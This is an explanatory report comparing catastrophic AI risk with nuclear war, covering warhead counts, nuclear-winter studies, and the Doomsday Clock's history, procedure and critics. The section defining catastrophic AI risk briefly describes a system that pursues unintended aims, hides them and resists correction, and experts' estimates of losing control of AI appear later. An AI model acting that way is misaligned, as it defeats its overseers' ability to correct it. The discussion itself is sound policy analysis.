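# Comparing AI catastrophe with nuclear risk: the Doomsday Clock, New START and the arms-control model

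## Nuclear weapons, catastrophic AI risk and why the two are compared

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often compare it to nuclear war, and many proposals for governing AI copy the treaties and agencies that states created to control nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in 1945 by scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project, considers AI when it sets its Doomsday Clock, on which midnight represents man-made global catastrophe. Some politicians and company heads want an international agency for AI modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. Others favour the model of arms control, in which rivals agree to limit the number, type, testing or use of weapons. The last such agreement on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the New START treaty, expired in February 2026, so the model is in difficulty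 as people propose to copy it for AI.

### Who holds nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia have most of them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that there were about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest were retired and waiting to be dismantled. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert.

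The same world total appears in the country estimates of Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which the Federation of American Scientists has since updated to the start of 2026:

| State | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
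| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

Most of the nine governments publish little about their weapons, so these figures are uncertain. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) bases its estimates mainly on reports and observations of each state's forces, and on how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the state has probably produced.

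Kristensen and colleagues estimate that nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, and most of the fall since then happened in the 1990s. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The estimate of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026, partly because Kristensen and Korda reassessed Russian forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this is the first time since 1972 that no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons, the long-range weapons with which the United States and Russia can strike each other's territory.

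Governments defend these arsenals chiefly by appeal to deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a cost greater than its gain.

### What a large nuclear war would do

A nuclear war would kill people directly through explosions and could kill many more through hunger. The evidence for these two causes of death differs in quality.

The direct effects of a nuclear explosion are well understood from the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and from about 2,000 test explosions. The tests mostly took place in isolated areas, however, so researchers learned less from them about the effects on people. A detonation produces heat that burns people and starts fires kilometres away, a shock wave that knocks down buildings, and radiation. Bursts near the ground also throw up radioactive debris, which comes down as fallout.

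Nuclear war could cause famine indirectly, through soot from burning cities. If many fires merge into a firestorm, the rising hot air may carry soot into the stratosphere. Rain washes out soot lower down within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere is above the rain and can stay for years, spread around the globe and block sunlight. The surface then cools, rainfall drops and harvests fail, including in countries that were not bombed. Scientists first described this "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

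The best-known recent estimates date from 2022, when Lili Xia and colleagues modelled how six amounts of soot would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. In their smallest case, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each over urban targets, which sends 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. About 27 million people die directly, and another 255 million have no food by the end of the second year. In the largest case, the United States and its allies fight Russia with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, which sends up 150 million tonnes of soot. World crop calories fall by around 90 per cent after three to four years. The bombs kill 360 million people, and hunger kills more than 5 billion.

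These totals depend heavily on how the survivors behave and whether countries keep trading. Xia's group assumed that food exporters stop exporting and that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock. If food were instead shared evenly across the world, people ate all the feed crops and households wasted nothing, the same models show enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, though nobody expects such perfect sharing after a nuclear war.

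The US Congress ordered a new review of the subject, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee set out four plausible wars for future modellers to use, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, and looked for weak links in the chain from detonation to famine. It did no modelling of its own and did not tie any particular war to an outcome, so the review contains no new death toll. Fallout was outside the committee's task.

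The National Academies committee found many gaps in knowledge. Researchers know little about how much of a modern city would burn, whether the fires would merge, how much black carbon they would emit and how high it would rise. Each of these uncertainties adds to the next. The committee had more confidence in the climate simulations than in the steps before and after them, which involve fires and human decisions. On food, it cites work that estimates average losses of 3 to 16 per cent for the major crops in the case with 5 million tonnes of soot, before counting any shortage of labour, fuel, fertiliser or seed.

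The sharpest dispute is over how much soot the fires would send into the stratosphere. Modellers at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, found that very little would get there, though critics point out that Hiroshima burned in a firestorm. Modellers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, did not estimate whether firestorms would form, but found a significant chance of soot rising that high if they did. Xia's group starts from wars in which firestorms do form. Smoke from the Canadian forest fires of 2017 and the Australian ones of 2019 and 2020 gives the group some support, because it warmed in the sun, rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. However, those fires put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, which is 250 times less than the smallest of the six war cases.

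The size of the war matters too. The National Academies committee judged that the wars plausible today are far smaller than those studied in the 1980s, and it assumed that a state would fire about half of its stockpile. Xia's largest case uses 4,400 weapons, which is more than twice the number in the committee's largest scenario and more than all the warheads now deployed in the world. But a war with fewer weapons can still produce a lot of soot. One of Xia's India–Pakistan cases uses only 500 weapons, all on urban targets, and still leaves 2.5 billion people without food. The figure of 5 billion is best read as the result for one very severe war, if the disputed fires behave as Xia's group expects. It could be much too high, but no one has yet produced a better estimate.

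Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reviews simulations of this damage. With 5 million tonnes of soot, older simulations gave a global ozone loss of 20 to 25 per cent, and newer ones give about 40 per cent. With 150 million tonnes, the loss peaks at around 75 per cent. The simulations assume a given amount of soot in the stratosphere, so the dispute over the fires applies to them too.

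### What catastrophic AI risk means

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. AI could cause such harm in three main ways.

The simplest risk is misuse, in which a person or a government uses an AI system to do damage on purpose. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives the example of a system that helps scientists design new drugs but could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

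In an accident, nobody intends the harm. The system makes a mistake, or people rely on it for something it cannot do well, and the consequences spread before anyone can stop them. For example, an AI system could misread data from a missile-warning network during a crisis.

The remaining route is a system that acts against human intent. Training gives the system aims its developers did not intend, and it pursues them competently and may hide them or resist correction. Deliberate nuclear attack and false alarm are close counterparts to AI misuse and accident, but nuclear weapons have no counterpart to this route, because a warhead has no aims. Anyone who thinks most of the danger from AI lies here should therefore expect less help from nuclear history than someone who worries mainly about misuse.

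The comparison mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, meaning specialised chips and the computing capacity they provide. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download are called open-weight models. Unlike a nuclear warhead, which has a single use, AI is a general-purpose technology that people use across the whole economy, as they use electricity.

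### How the comparison became common

The comparison predates the current AI boom, but it became common in 2023. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and within months 100 million people were using it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by many leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

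Klyman and Piliero collect some of the public remarks from this period. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, spoke of a "significantly higher risk" from AI than from nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to bombs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to an agency with a very different job, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which checks whether the country's nuclear power plants are safe.

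*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look for lessons in comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz attributes the comparison's appeal to the fact that both technologies could bring large benefits and great harm, that the harm could reach whole societies, and that the rivalry over AI reminds people of the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

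### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often conflate three claims: that AI could do as much harm as a nuclear war, that such harm is at least as likely as nuclear war, and that the kind of arrangements that restrained nuclear weapons would also work for AI. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and each needs its own evidence.

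The harm from a nuclear war has a firm lower bound. The weapons exist, their direct effects are known, and a large exchange would kill many millions of people even if no soot reached the stratosphere. AI has no such record, and in 2024 Klyman and Piliero listed among the differences that it had not yet caused mass deaths. Anyone arguing that AI could cause harm on a nuclear scale therefore has to describe a specific route and show that each step is feasible. For a terrorist using AI to make a neurotoxin, that means showing that the model supplies something the terrorist could not easily find elsewhere, and that the remaining obstacles, such as materials and laboratory skill, are not enough to stop the attack. The argument about famine after a nuclear war is somewhat similar, because researchers can test single links in it but not the whole chain.

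Likelihood is separate from severity, because a very large harm may be very improbable. The word "risk" can refer to either, so Musk's remark could mean that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a nuclear one, that it is more likely, or both. The signers of the 2023 statement endorsed a ranking of priorities but no probability. Past frequencies are little help because there has never been an AI catastrophe or a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and the published probabilities for both rest largely on judgement.

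The governance claim does not follow from the other two, even if both are true, because dangers of similar size can call for different institutions. Klyman and Piliero accept that AI and nuclear weapons both pose catastrophic risks, but they argue that copying nuclear controls will fail, mainly because AI development is spread across many private firms and a finished model is easy to copy. Pandemics are another example. The 2023 statement put them beside nuclear war, yet the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspection agency like the one in the nuclear field.

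Policymakers can also learn from nuclear arms control without accepting that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful where the technologies differ, because finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI is itself a lesson. A government that doubts AI will ever do as much harm as a nuclear war could still want to know how inspectors track uranium before it tries to track chips.

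## How the Doomsday Clock is set

The Science and Security Board, a panel of experts at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, sets the Doomsday Clock by discussion rather than by formula. In January 2026 the board set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been, and gave AI as one of several reasons. Its discussion of AI was mostly about how people might misuse the technology or rely on it too much, and did not explicitly mention the possibility of humans losing control of it.

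### From a magazine cover to a committee

In 1947 the Bulletin was turning from a newsletter into a magazine and needed a cover. It hired Martyl Langsdorf, an artist whose husband had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. She first thought of using the symbol for uranium, according to The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, a 2022 interview with Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president. She settled on a clock instead and set the hands at seven minutes to midnight. *A history of the Doomsday Clock in 4 minutes* (English, 2024) quotes her explanation that the time looked right on the page and "suited my eye". The first setting was therefore arbitrary, and only the later changes reflect anyone's judgement about danger.

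The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, first moved the Clock in 1949, setting it to three minutes to midnight after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Beard and Bronson (2023) argue in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that this decision turned the Clock from a static picture into a working symbol.

Rabinowitch went on setting the time alone until his death in 1973. He was a scientist and a leader of the disarmament movement who spoke fluent Russian. He talked constantly with experts inside and outside governments, then made his own decision and explained his reasons in the magazine. He wanted the Clock to follow lasting changes in the level of danger rather than short-term changes in international politics, and it did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

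The directors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists probably set the Clock between 1973 and 2008, although the usual account, found for example in Axios' *What to know about 2023's Doomsday Clock announcement* (2023), is that the Science and Security Board has done so since 1973. The Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* traces that group back to a board of directors that dates from 1945. A vote in 2008 split the directors into the Science and Security Board and a separate Governing Board.

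### Who sits on the board

In April 2024 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed 18 people on the board, including Bronson and the executive chair, the former California governor Jerry Brown. The largest group were specialists in nuclear weapons and security policy, several of whom had worked in the White House, the Pentagon or the State Department. Others were climate scientists and experts in medicine, public health and defence against biological attack. The chair, Daniel Holz, is an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago who took part in the first detection of gravitational waves.

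None of the 18 was an AI researcher by profession. The closest were Herbert Lin, who studies cybersecurity and information warfare at Stanford, and Robert Latiff, a retired air force general who writes about technology in war.

The membership has changed a little since then. In 2025 the board gained Jill Hruby, a former head of the agency that looks after American nuclear warheads (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Jill Hruby joins the Science and Security Board*, 2025). In June 2026 it gained Jeffrey Lewis, a scholar of China's nuclear forces. Lewis also serves on the AI company Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in the company's own models (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). His appointment gives the board some direct knowledge of frontier models, but he has a tie to a company whose products the board has to judge.

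A second body, the Board of Sponsors, advises but does not decide. This group of eminent supporters included 13 Nobel laureates at the time of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2020 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2020) and eight in 2026.

### The yearly procedure

The board meets twice a year. Holz described how it works in February 2026, in an interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the risk of human extinction. Together with the accounts that Bronson and Axios give, this yields the following steps:

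1. Members divide into groups by subject. Each group writes a white paper on what has happened in its field over the past year and what worries it.
2. The groups present their papers to the whole board.
3. Members consult colleagues in other disciplines and the Board of Sponsors.
4. The board discusses whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years, and continues until it reaches a consensus on the time.
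5. The Bulletin announces the time in late January and publishes a statement with the reasons. The board can also decide to leave the Clock where it is.

Holz told Shapira that there is "no math involved" in the decision, and Bronson told The Walrus the same thing. Many board members run computer models in their own research, but nobody feeds data into a computer to calculate the Clock's time.

Holz wants to make the process more formal and has begun work on a "doomsday equation", which would include a term for each danger, a starting probability for each term, and the ways the dangers affect one another. Holz has found that each danger taken alone gives a reasonable-sounding number, but even a mild link between them changes the total radically. Holz hopes the equation will one day help set the clock, but it is still a personal project.

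Because the board compares each year with earlier ones, it can leave the Clock unchanged after a shocking event. In January 2022 the board kept the Clock at 100 seconds to midnight, and Russia invaded Ukraine a month later. The Bulletin can move the hands at any time, but Bronson told The Walrus that it chose not to, because the board had already taken the rising tension into account. The board moved the Clock in January 2023.

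### The main settings since 1947

The Bulletin has moved the hands 27 times, 19 of them towards midnight and eight away from it. The table lists the turning points and the main reasons given for each. The second column shows the change from the previous setting, which is not always in the table.

| Year | Setting | Main stated reasons | Treaty signed or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance, on the magazine's cover | None |
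| 1949 | 7 to 3 minutes | The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb | None |
| 1953 | 3 to 2 minutes | The United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs | None |
| 1963 | 7 to 12 minutes | The two powers agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere | **Signed:** Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1991 | 10 to 17 minutes | The Cold War was ending and both powers were cutting their arsenals | **Signed:** START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty |
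| 2007 | 7 to 5 minutes | North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, Iran had nuclear ambitions, and climate change counted for the first time | None |
| 2018 | 2½ to 2 minutes | Leaders had failed to deal with nuclear dangers, especially over North Korea, or with climate change | None |
| 2020 | 2 minutes to 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate dangers continued, while disinformation spread and treaties broke down | **Lost:** Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |
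| 2023 | 100 to 90 seconds | Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the risk of nuclear escalation | None yet; Russia suspended New START four weeks later |
| 2025 | 90 to 89 seconds | Earlier dangers continued, and the use of AI grew in war and on social media | None |
| 2026 | 89 to 85 seconds | The major powers became more aggressive and international cooperation weakened | **About to be lost:** New START |

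Some of the largest changes took several steps. The Clock went from 12 minutes to midnight in 1972 to three in 1984, as talks between the United States and the Soviet Union stalled. Over the next seven years it moved back to 17 minutes. Beard and Bronson connect the move back with the INF Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, with START I, and with the political changes at the end of the Cold War.

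Arms control is the most common reason for moving the Clock back. Five of the eight backward moves (1963, 1969, 1972, 1988 and 1991) followed the signing of a nuclear treaty. The 1960 move followed better scientific and political contact between the two blocs, and the 1990 move followed the fall of the Berlin Wall. The most recent was in 2010, when the United States and Russia were negotiating New START. However, states usually sign treaties when their relations are already improving, so these dates do not show how much of each move was due to the treaty.

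Signing an agreement is not always enough to move the Clock back. In 2016 the board saw two hopeful developments, the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement, but noted that states still had to carry them out. A year later, after a change of government in the United States, the board moved the Clock forward. Bronson told The Walrus that the board had hoped to move it back.

Moves towards midnight have more varied causes, including weapons tests, wars and new kinds of weapon. The loss of a treaty contributed to some of them, such as the 2002 move, which came soon after the United States announced that it would leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But the first two moves towards midnight happened before any nuclear treaty existed.

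### Why the Clock covers more than nuclear weapons

For its first 60 years the Clock was mainly about nuclear war. The Bulletin had written about other dangers for much of that time. In 1978, for instance, it published a cover story concluding that mankind was warming the Earth. But it formally included climate change in the setting only in 2007, as Beard and Bronson explain. It later added a third factor, disruptive technologies, which includes AI, biotechnology and the spread of false information online.

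Beard and Bronson point out that a nuclear exchange could happen within minutes and that only a few leaders could order one, whereas the climate changes slowly and almost everyone contributes. They still consider the two risks comparably severe. Holz, who is more cautious, conceded to Shapira that climate change alone, over the coming decades, is not on the level of a full nuclear war, but argued that it belongs in the Clock because it makes other dangers worse. Heat and failed harvests could drive tens of millions of people from their homes, the resulting instability could lead to war, and the war could become nuclear. It would then be hard to tell which risk had caused the catastrophe.

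Holz applies the same reasoning to AI. If an AI system in a nuclear command centre made an error that started a war, the deaths could count as either an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one. Using a single Clock setting for all the dangers avoids having to choose, though critics object to combining such different risks.

Biology has become more prominent too. The 2026 statement has separate chapters on biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change and disruptive technologies. Holz told Shapira that in recent years the biologists' presentation has regularly frightened the rest of the board most. Their latest concern is "mirror life". Many molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form of each type. Scientists may one day be able to build bacteria from the opposite forms. Natural predators and immune systems might be unable to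 attack such bacteria, which could then spread without limit. In December 2024 scientists from nine countries called on their colleagues not to make them.

### What the board has written about AI

AI entered the statements gradually. In 2019 the board listed it among technological dangers, along with synthetic biology and cyberwarfare. In 2020 the board's main technological complaint was that online disinformation was making it harder to deal with nuclear weapons and climate change. The 2023 statement included disruptive technologies among its reasons but was mainly about the war in Ukraine.

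In January 2024 the board kept the Clock at 90 seconds to midnight despite growing concern about AI, as Tech.co reported in *What Is the Doomsday Clock and How Is AI Impacting It?* Bronson explained the board's thinking in public remarks a few weeks later, which Shapira replayed to Holz. Bronson said the warnings of AI scientists sounded familiar to the Bulletin, which was founded by worried nuclear scientists, and that the Bulletin thought it should listen. But it was "not yet convinced that it's existential", because AI might still be a tool that people control.

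In January 2025 the board made AI a more definite part of its case for moving the clock, noting AI's growing use on the battlefield and on social media. The clock moved only one second that year, and the older dangers were still the main reason.

The fullest treatment so far is in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 statement. A little more than half of it concerns AI, and the rest is about political disinformation, cuts to American science, and weapons in space. The board gave credit to AI for some scientific discoveries, such as better predictions of the structure of proteins. It then raised several worries:

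- **Errors.** Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, still state falsehoods with confidence, yet people are using them in critical processes.
- **Biology.** AI might help someone design new pathogens. Elsewhere in the statement the board warned that humans might have no effective defence against them.
- **Military command.** Armed forces increasingly use AI in command and control, the systems through which leaders direct their forces. The board considered this most dangerous where nuclear weapons are involved. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use them, but that AI might become part of the systems that advise that person. The board replied that heavy dependence on a system nobody can see inside would be a serious danger even then.
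- **Information.** AI makes it cheaper to produce false text and video, which makes it harder for societies to agree on how to deal with any of the other threats.
- **Weak regulation.** The US government had revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety, and the European Union was under pressure to delay or weaken parts of its AI Act.

These worries cover misuse and accidents, but not the possibility of a system that acts against human intent. Shapira raised this omission with Holz, who replied that the board does discuss the possibility: "We may not explicitly list it, but it's definitely one of the reasons" for the growing concern about AI. Holz expected later statements to be more specific.

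Holz put the chance of humans losing control of a superintelligent AI by 2050 at 10 or 20 per cent, though he was very uncertain and said the figure should possibly be much higher. Shapira put it at about 50 per cent. Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear policy expert on the board, has praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

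Holz gave several reasons why the official text is more restrained. The board has to compress everything into one number and a clear message. It mainly looks back over the past year and tries not to make too many predictions. Holz also considers the risk of nuclear war easier to estimate, because the Cold War provides some history, while a "cloud of uncertainty" surrounds AI.

Citing the Clock as an expert verdict that AI could wipe out humanity goes beyond what the board has published. But the board's statement doesn't show that its members consider the danger negligible, either.

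Since January, two members have spoken about AI in public. Holz gave an interview to an American outlet in September 2026. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) summarised it in *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), whose headline calls AI the atomic bomb of this era. Holz described AI as an extremely urgent threat and as a new and exceptionally powerful technology, as atomic power once was. Asked about researchers who put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, Holz welcomed that people could at last discuss such risks worldwide. This language is stronger than the board's in January, but Holz was comparing how powerful the two technologies are, not how likely each is to cause a catastrophe.

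Lin's concern is closer to the official text. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI systems could help cause a nuclear war. In a crisis, AI could reinforce the blind spots in human judgement, speed up escalation and give leaders more information than they can absorb.

### The move of January 2026

On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), it attributed the move overall to a "failure of leadership". A year earlier it had warned that any delay in changing course would make catastrophe more likely. In the board's view, Russia, China, the United States and other major countries had instead become more aggressive and nationalistic, which was destroying the cooperation needed to reduce all the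 risks. The board did not say how much each danger contributed to the four-second change.

Its nuclear reasons are the most detailed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), describes three conflicts in 2025 that could have escalated:

- In Ukraine, Russia continued to make thinly veiled nuclear threats, and Russian drones entered the airspace of NATO countries.
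- India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours in May. Both used drones and missiles in ways they never had before, and both engaged in nuclear brinkmanship.
- Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. Afterwards nobody outside Iran could say what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is enough for several weapons even without further enrichment. The board thought that the attacks might have set the Iranian programme back, or might have persuaded Iran to seek a bomb in secret.

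The board also saw the beginnings of a full arms race. China was adding warheads quickly, and China, Russia and the United States were modernising the missiles and aircraft that carry them. The United States was planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system with interceptors in space. The board counts this as a danger because such defences stop some missiles at best and give rivals a reason to build more. Doubts about American protection had led people in Europe, South Korea and Japan to discuss nuclear options of their own. The nuclear powers had almost stopped talking about how to avoid a war, and New START was about to expire.

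On climate, the board noted that atmospheric carbon dioxide had reached 150 per cent of its preindustrial level and that 2024 was the warmest year in a 175-year record. Europe had seen more than 60,000 heat-related deaths for the third time in four years. The board criticised the political response, especially that of the US government, which it accused of waging war on renewable energy.

In biology, the board named four developments: mirror life, the design of pathogens with AI, growing concern about state weapons programmes, and the decline of the American public health system, which it thought was perhaps the most immediate problem.

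The board added the rise of autocratic leaders, though it did not treat autocracy as an existential threat in itself. It argued that leaders who see the world as a contest between "us" and "them" cooperate less and answer to fewer people, which makes all the other dangers harder to reverse.

The statement ends with four sets of remedies:

| Danger | What the board asked for |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The United States and Russia should resume talks on limiting their arsenals. All nuclear-armed states should avoid destabilising missile defences and continue to refrain from explosive tests. |
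| Biological threats | Governments should prevent the creation of mirror life, through international agreements and national rules, and cooperate to reduce the chance that anyone uses AI to create biological threats. |
| Climate change | The US Congress should pay for a rapid shift away from fossil fuels. |
| Military AI | The United States, Russia and China should discuss guidelines on AI in their armed forces, particularly in nuclear command and control. |

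The recommendations in the nuclear chapter are more specific. The board wanted Washington and Moscow to keep to New START's main limits, exchange data as a sign of good faith and start negotiating at once. It asked all nuclear rivals to learn about each other's doctrines and plans, and to set up channels for communicating in a crisis. New START expired nine days after the announcement.

Two of the four sets of remedies involve AI, but they concern particular uses of it and would not limit how capable AI models become or how much compute a company may use to train one. The board wanted numerical limits on nuclear weapons but asked only for talks about guidelines for military AI. Holz told Shapira that a pause in AI development would probably be good for the world. But Holz did not want to rely on a pause, given the enormous investment in AI and the poor relations between the major powers,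 and also favoured regulation and safety research.

### The next announcement

The next setting is due in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026). In early December 2026 the Bulletin did not appear to have named a day. It may not do so until shortly before the event, since it was advertising the last announcement in its 5 January newsletter, three weeks ahead (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The announcements of 2023, 2025 and 2026 all took place on the fourth Tuesday of January, which in 2027 is the 26th.

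## What the Clock's setting does and does not measure

The Clock's setting shows how worried the Science and Security Board is, and whether it thinks the danger has grown or shrunk. The setting does not give a probability, a date or a number of deaths. Because it covers several dangers, it cannot show whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Surveys and forecasting studies do give probabilities, but they disagree widely, especially about AI.

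### Why the seconds are not probabilities

The Clock stood at 17 minutes (1,020 seconds) to midnight in 1991 and now stands at 85 seconds, a twelfth of that. Nobody claims this means the world is 12 times as dangerous as it was in 1991.

The size of each move is also hard to interpret. The first Soviet atomic test moved the hands by four minutes in 1949, while all the board's concerns in January 2026 moved them by four seconds. The hands were much closer to midnight in 2026 and had less room to move, so the difference doesn't mean that the news of 1949 was 60 times worse. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), Joseph Cirincione, a veteran nuclear policy expert, said he believes the world is "seconds away from nuclear catastrophe", but asked what it would mean to go from 89 seconds to 75.

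Sandberg (2015), in *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight*, concludes that the Clock measures how urgent the situation feels to the people who run it, not time, probability or distance. Sandberg compares it to the World Economic Forum's report on global risks, which records how concerned people are about each risk. The experts could be badly wrong about the risks, but their concerns are still a useful starting point for discussion.

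Settings from different decades are even harder to compare, because the Clock has covered more than nuclear war since 2007. The 2026 record shows that today's board is very worried about a long list of dangers, but different people chose the Cold War settings, based on a shorter list. News reports tend to leave this out. 凤凰网, for example, reported that the scientists consider the overall risk worse than at the tensest time of the Cold War.

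### The Cuban missile crisis

The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight before, during and after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the tensest time of the Cold War. The United States had discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. In 1963 the Clock moved back to 12 minutes. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* that the Clock is inconsistent, since it was further from midnight in 1962 than in the much calmer year of 2007, when it stood at five minutes.

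Part of the reason is that the crisis was over within days, which was "too quick for the clock to respond", according to UnHerd's *It’s time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (2020). Some of the most frightening facts were also secret at the time. Nobody at the Bulletin knew that a Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, had been arguing against starting a war. The magazine did respond with a series of editorials between December 1962 and February 1963, which Wargowski's *Deja Vu and Nuclear Roulette* (2022) collects.

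The other part is a matter of principle. Eugene Rabinowitch, who set the Clock at the time, wrote that it should ignore short-term ups and downs and show "basic changes in the level of continuous danger" of the nuclear age. The Bulletin quoted this passage in its 2007 statement, which is reproduced in HarpGamer's *5 Minutes to Midnight*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) likewise argues that the Clock follows trends, including how well leaders respond to a crisis, and that they responded well to this one. The two governments set up a hotline between their capitals and negotiated a treaty that ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

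This is a reasonable defence of the 1963 move, but it doesn't justify the setting before the crisis. In 1960 Rabinowitch had moved the hands back from two minutes to seven because the two blocs were getting on better. Less than three years later they had their most dangerous confrontation. Either the world was very unlucky in 1962 or the continuous danger was greater than Rabinowitch thought.

By leaving out crises, the Clock may also leave out a large share of the total risk. The astronomer Martin Rees, a contributor to the Bulletin's 2012 collection, recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at one stage of the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If the lower figure was right, those few days were about as dangerous as 40 years with a steady 1 per cent chance of war each year.

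In 2007, climate change counted towards the setting for the first time, and North Korea had just tested a nuclear weapon. But The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* argues that nuclear danger alone is no greater now than in the 1960s and 1970s, when the Clock stood between seven and 12 minutes to midnight. The long-term risks that the board describes today existed then too, alongside a more immediate danger of war. Rabinowitch's principle does not answer this objection, because the objection is about the continuous danger, not a passing crisis.

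### No stated method

Alex Barasch complained in Slate in 2018 that the Bulletin neither explains its method nor tries to quantify it. Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, asks where the formal methodology is and whether anyone has peer-reviewed it. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors until 2018, conceded much of this when he told The New Republic that the number comes out of a great deal of discussion and is "frankly arbitrary" (quoted in Gizmodo Australia). In January 2020 he argued in The Wall Street Journal that the Clock should be retired (reported in Brane Space, 2020).

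In a Q&A reproduced by Transcend, the Bulletin compares itself to a doctor making a diagnosis and says it isn't forecasting. The board looks at figures such as the number and kinds of nuclear weapons, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and the rate of sea level rise, then considers what leaders, citizens and institutions are doing about the dangers.

Some of the events in question are very rare and others have never happened, so there is little data for calculating their probabilities. In remarks quoted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, its then executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also defended the Clock as valuable because the board bases it on "solid scientific and geopolitical analysis". The Oxford Martin School's *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking* even counts the lack of probabilities as an advantage, since any probability would be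 extremely hard to estimate and would cause endless argument.

These replies justify the board's written analysis better than they justify the number. Readers can check what the board wrote about Iranian uranium or Chinese warheads, but the board does not explain why those facts lead to 85 seconds rather than 70 or 150. Another panel could agree with the whole analysis and choose a different time, and nothing would show which panel was right. A doctor's diagnosis is different because other doctors can repeat the tests, and the patient's later health will often confirm or refute it.

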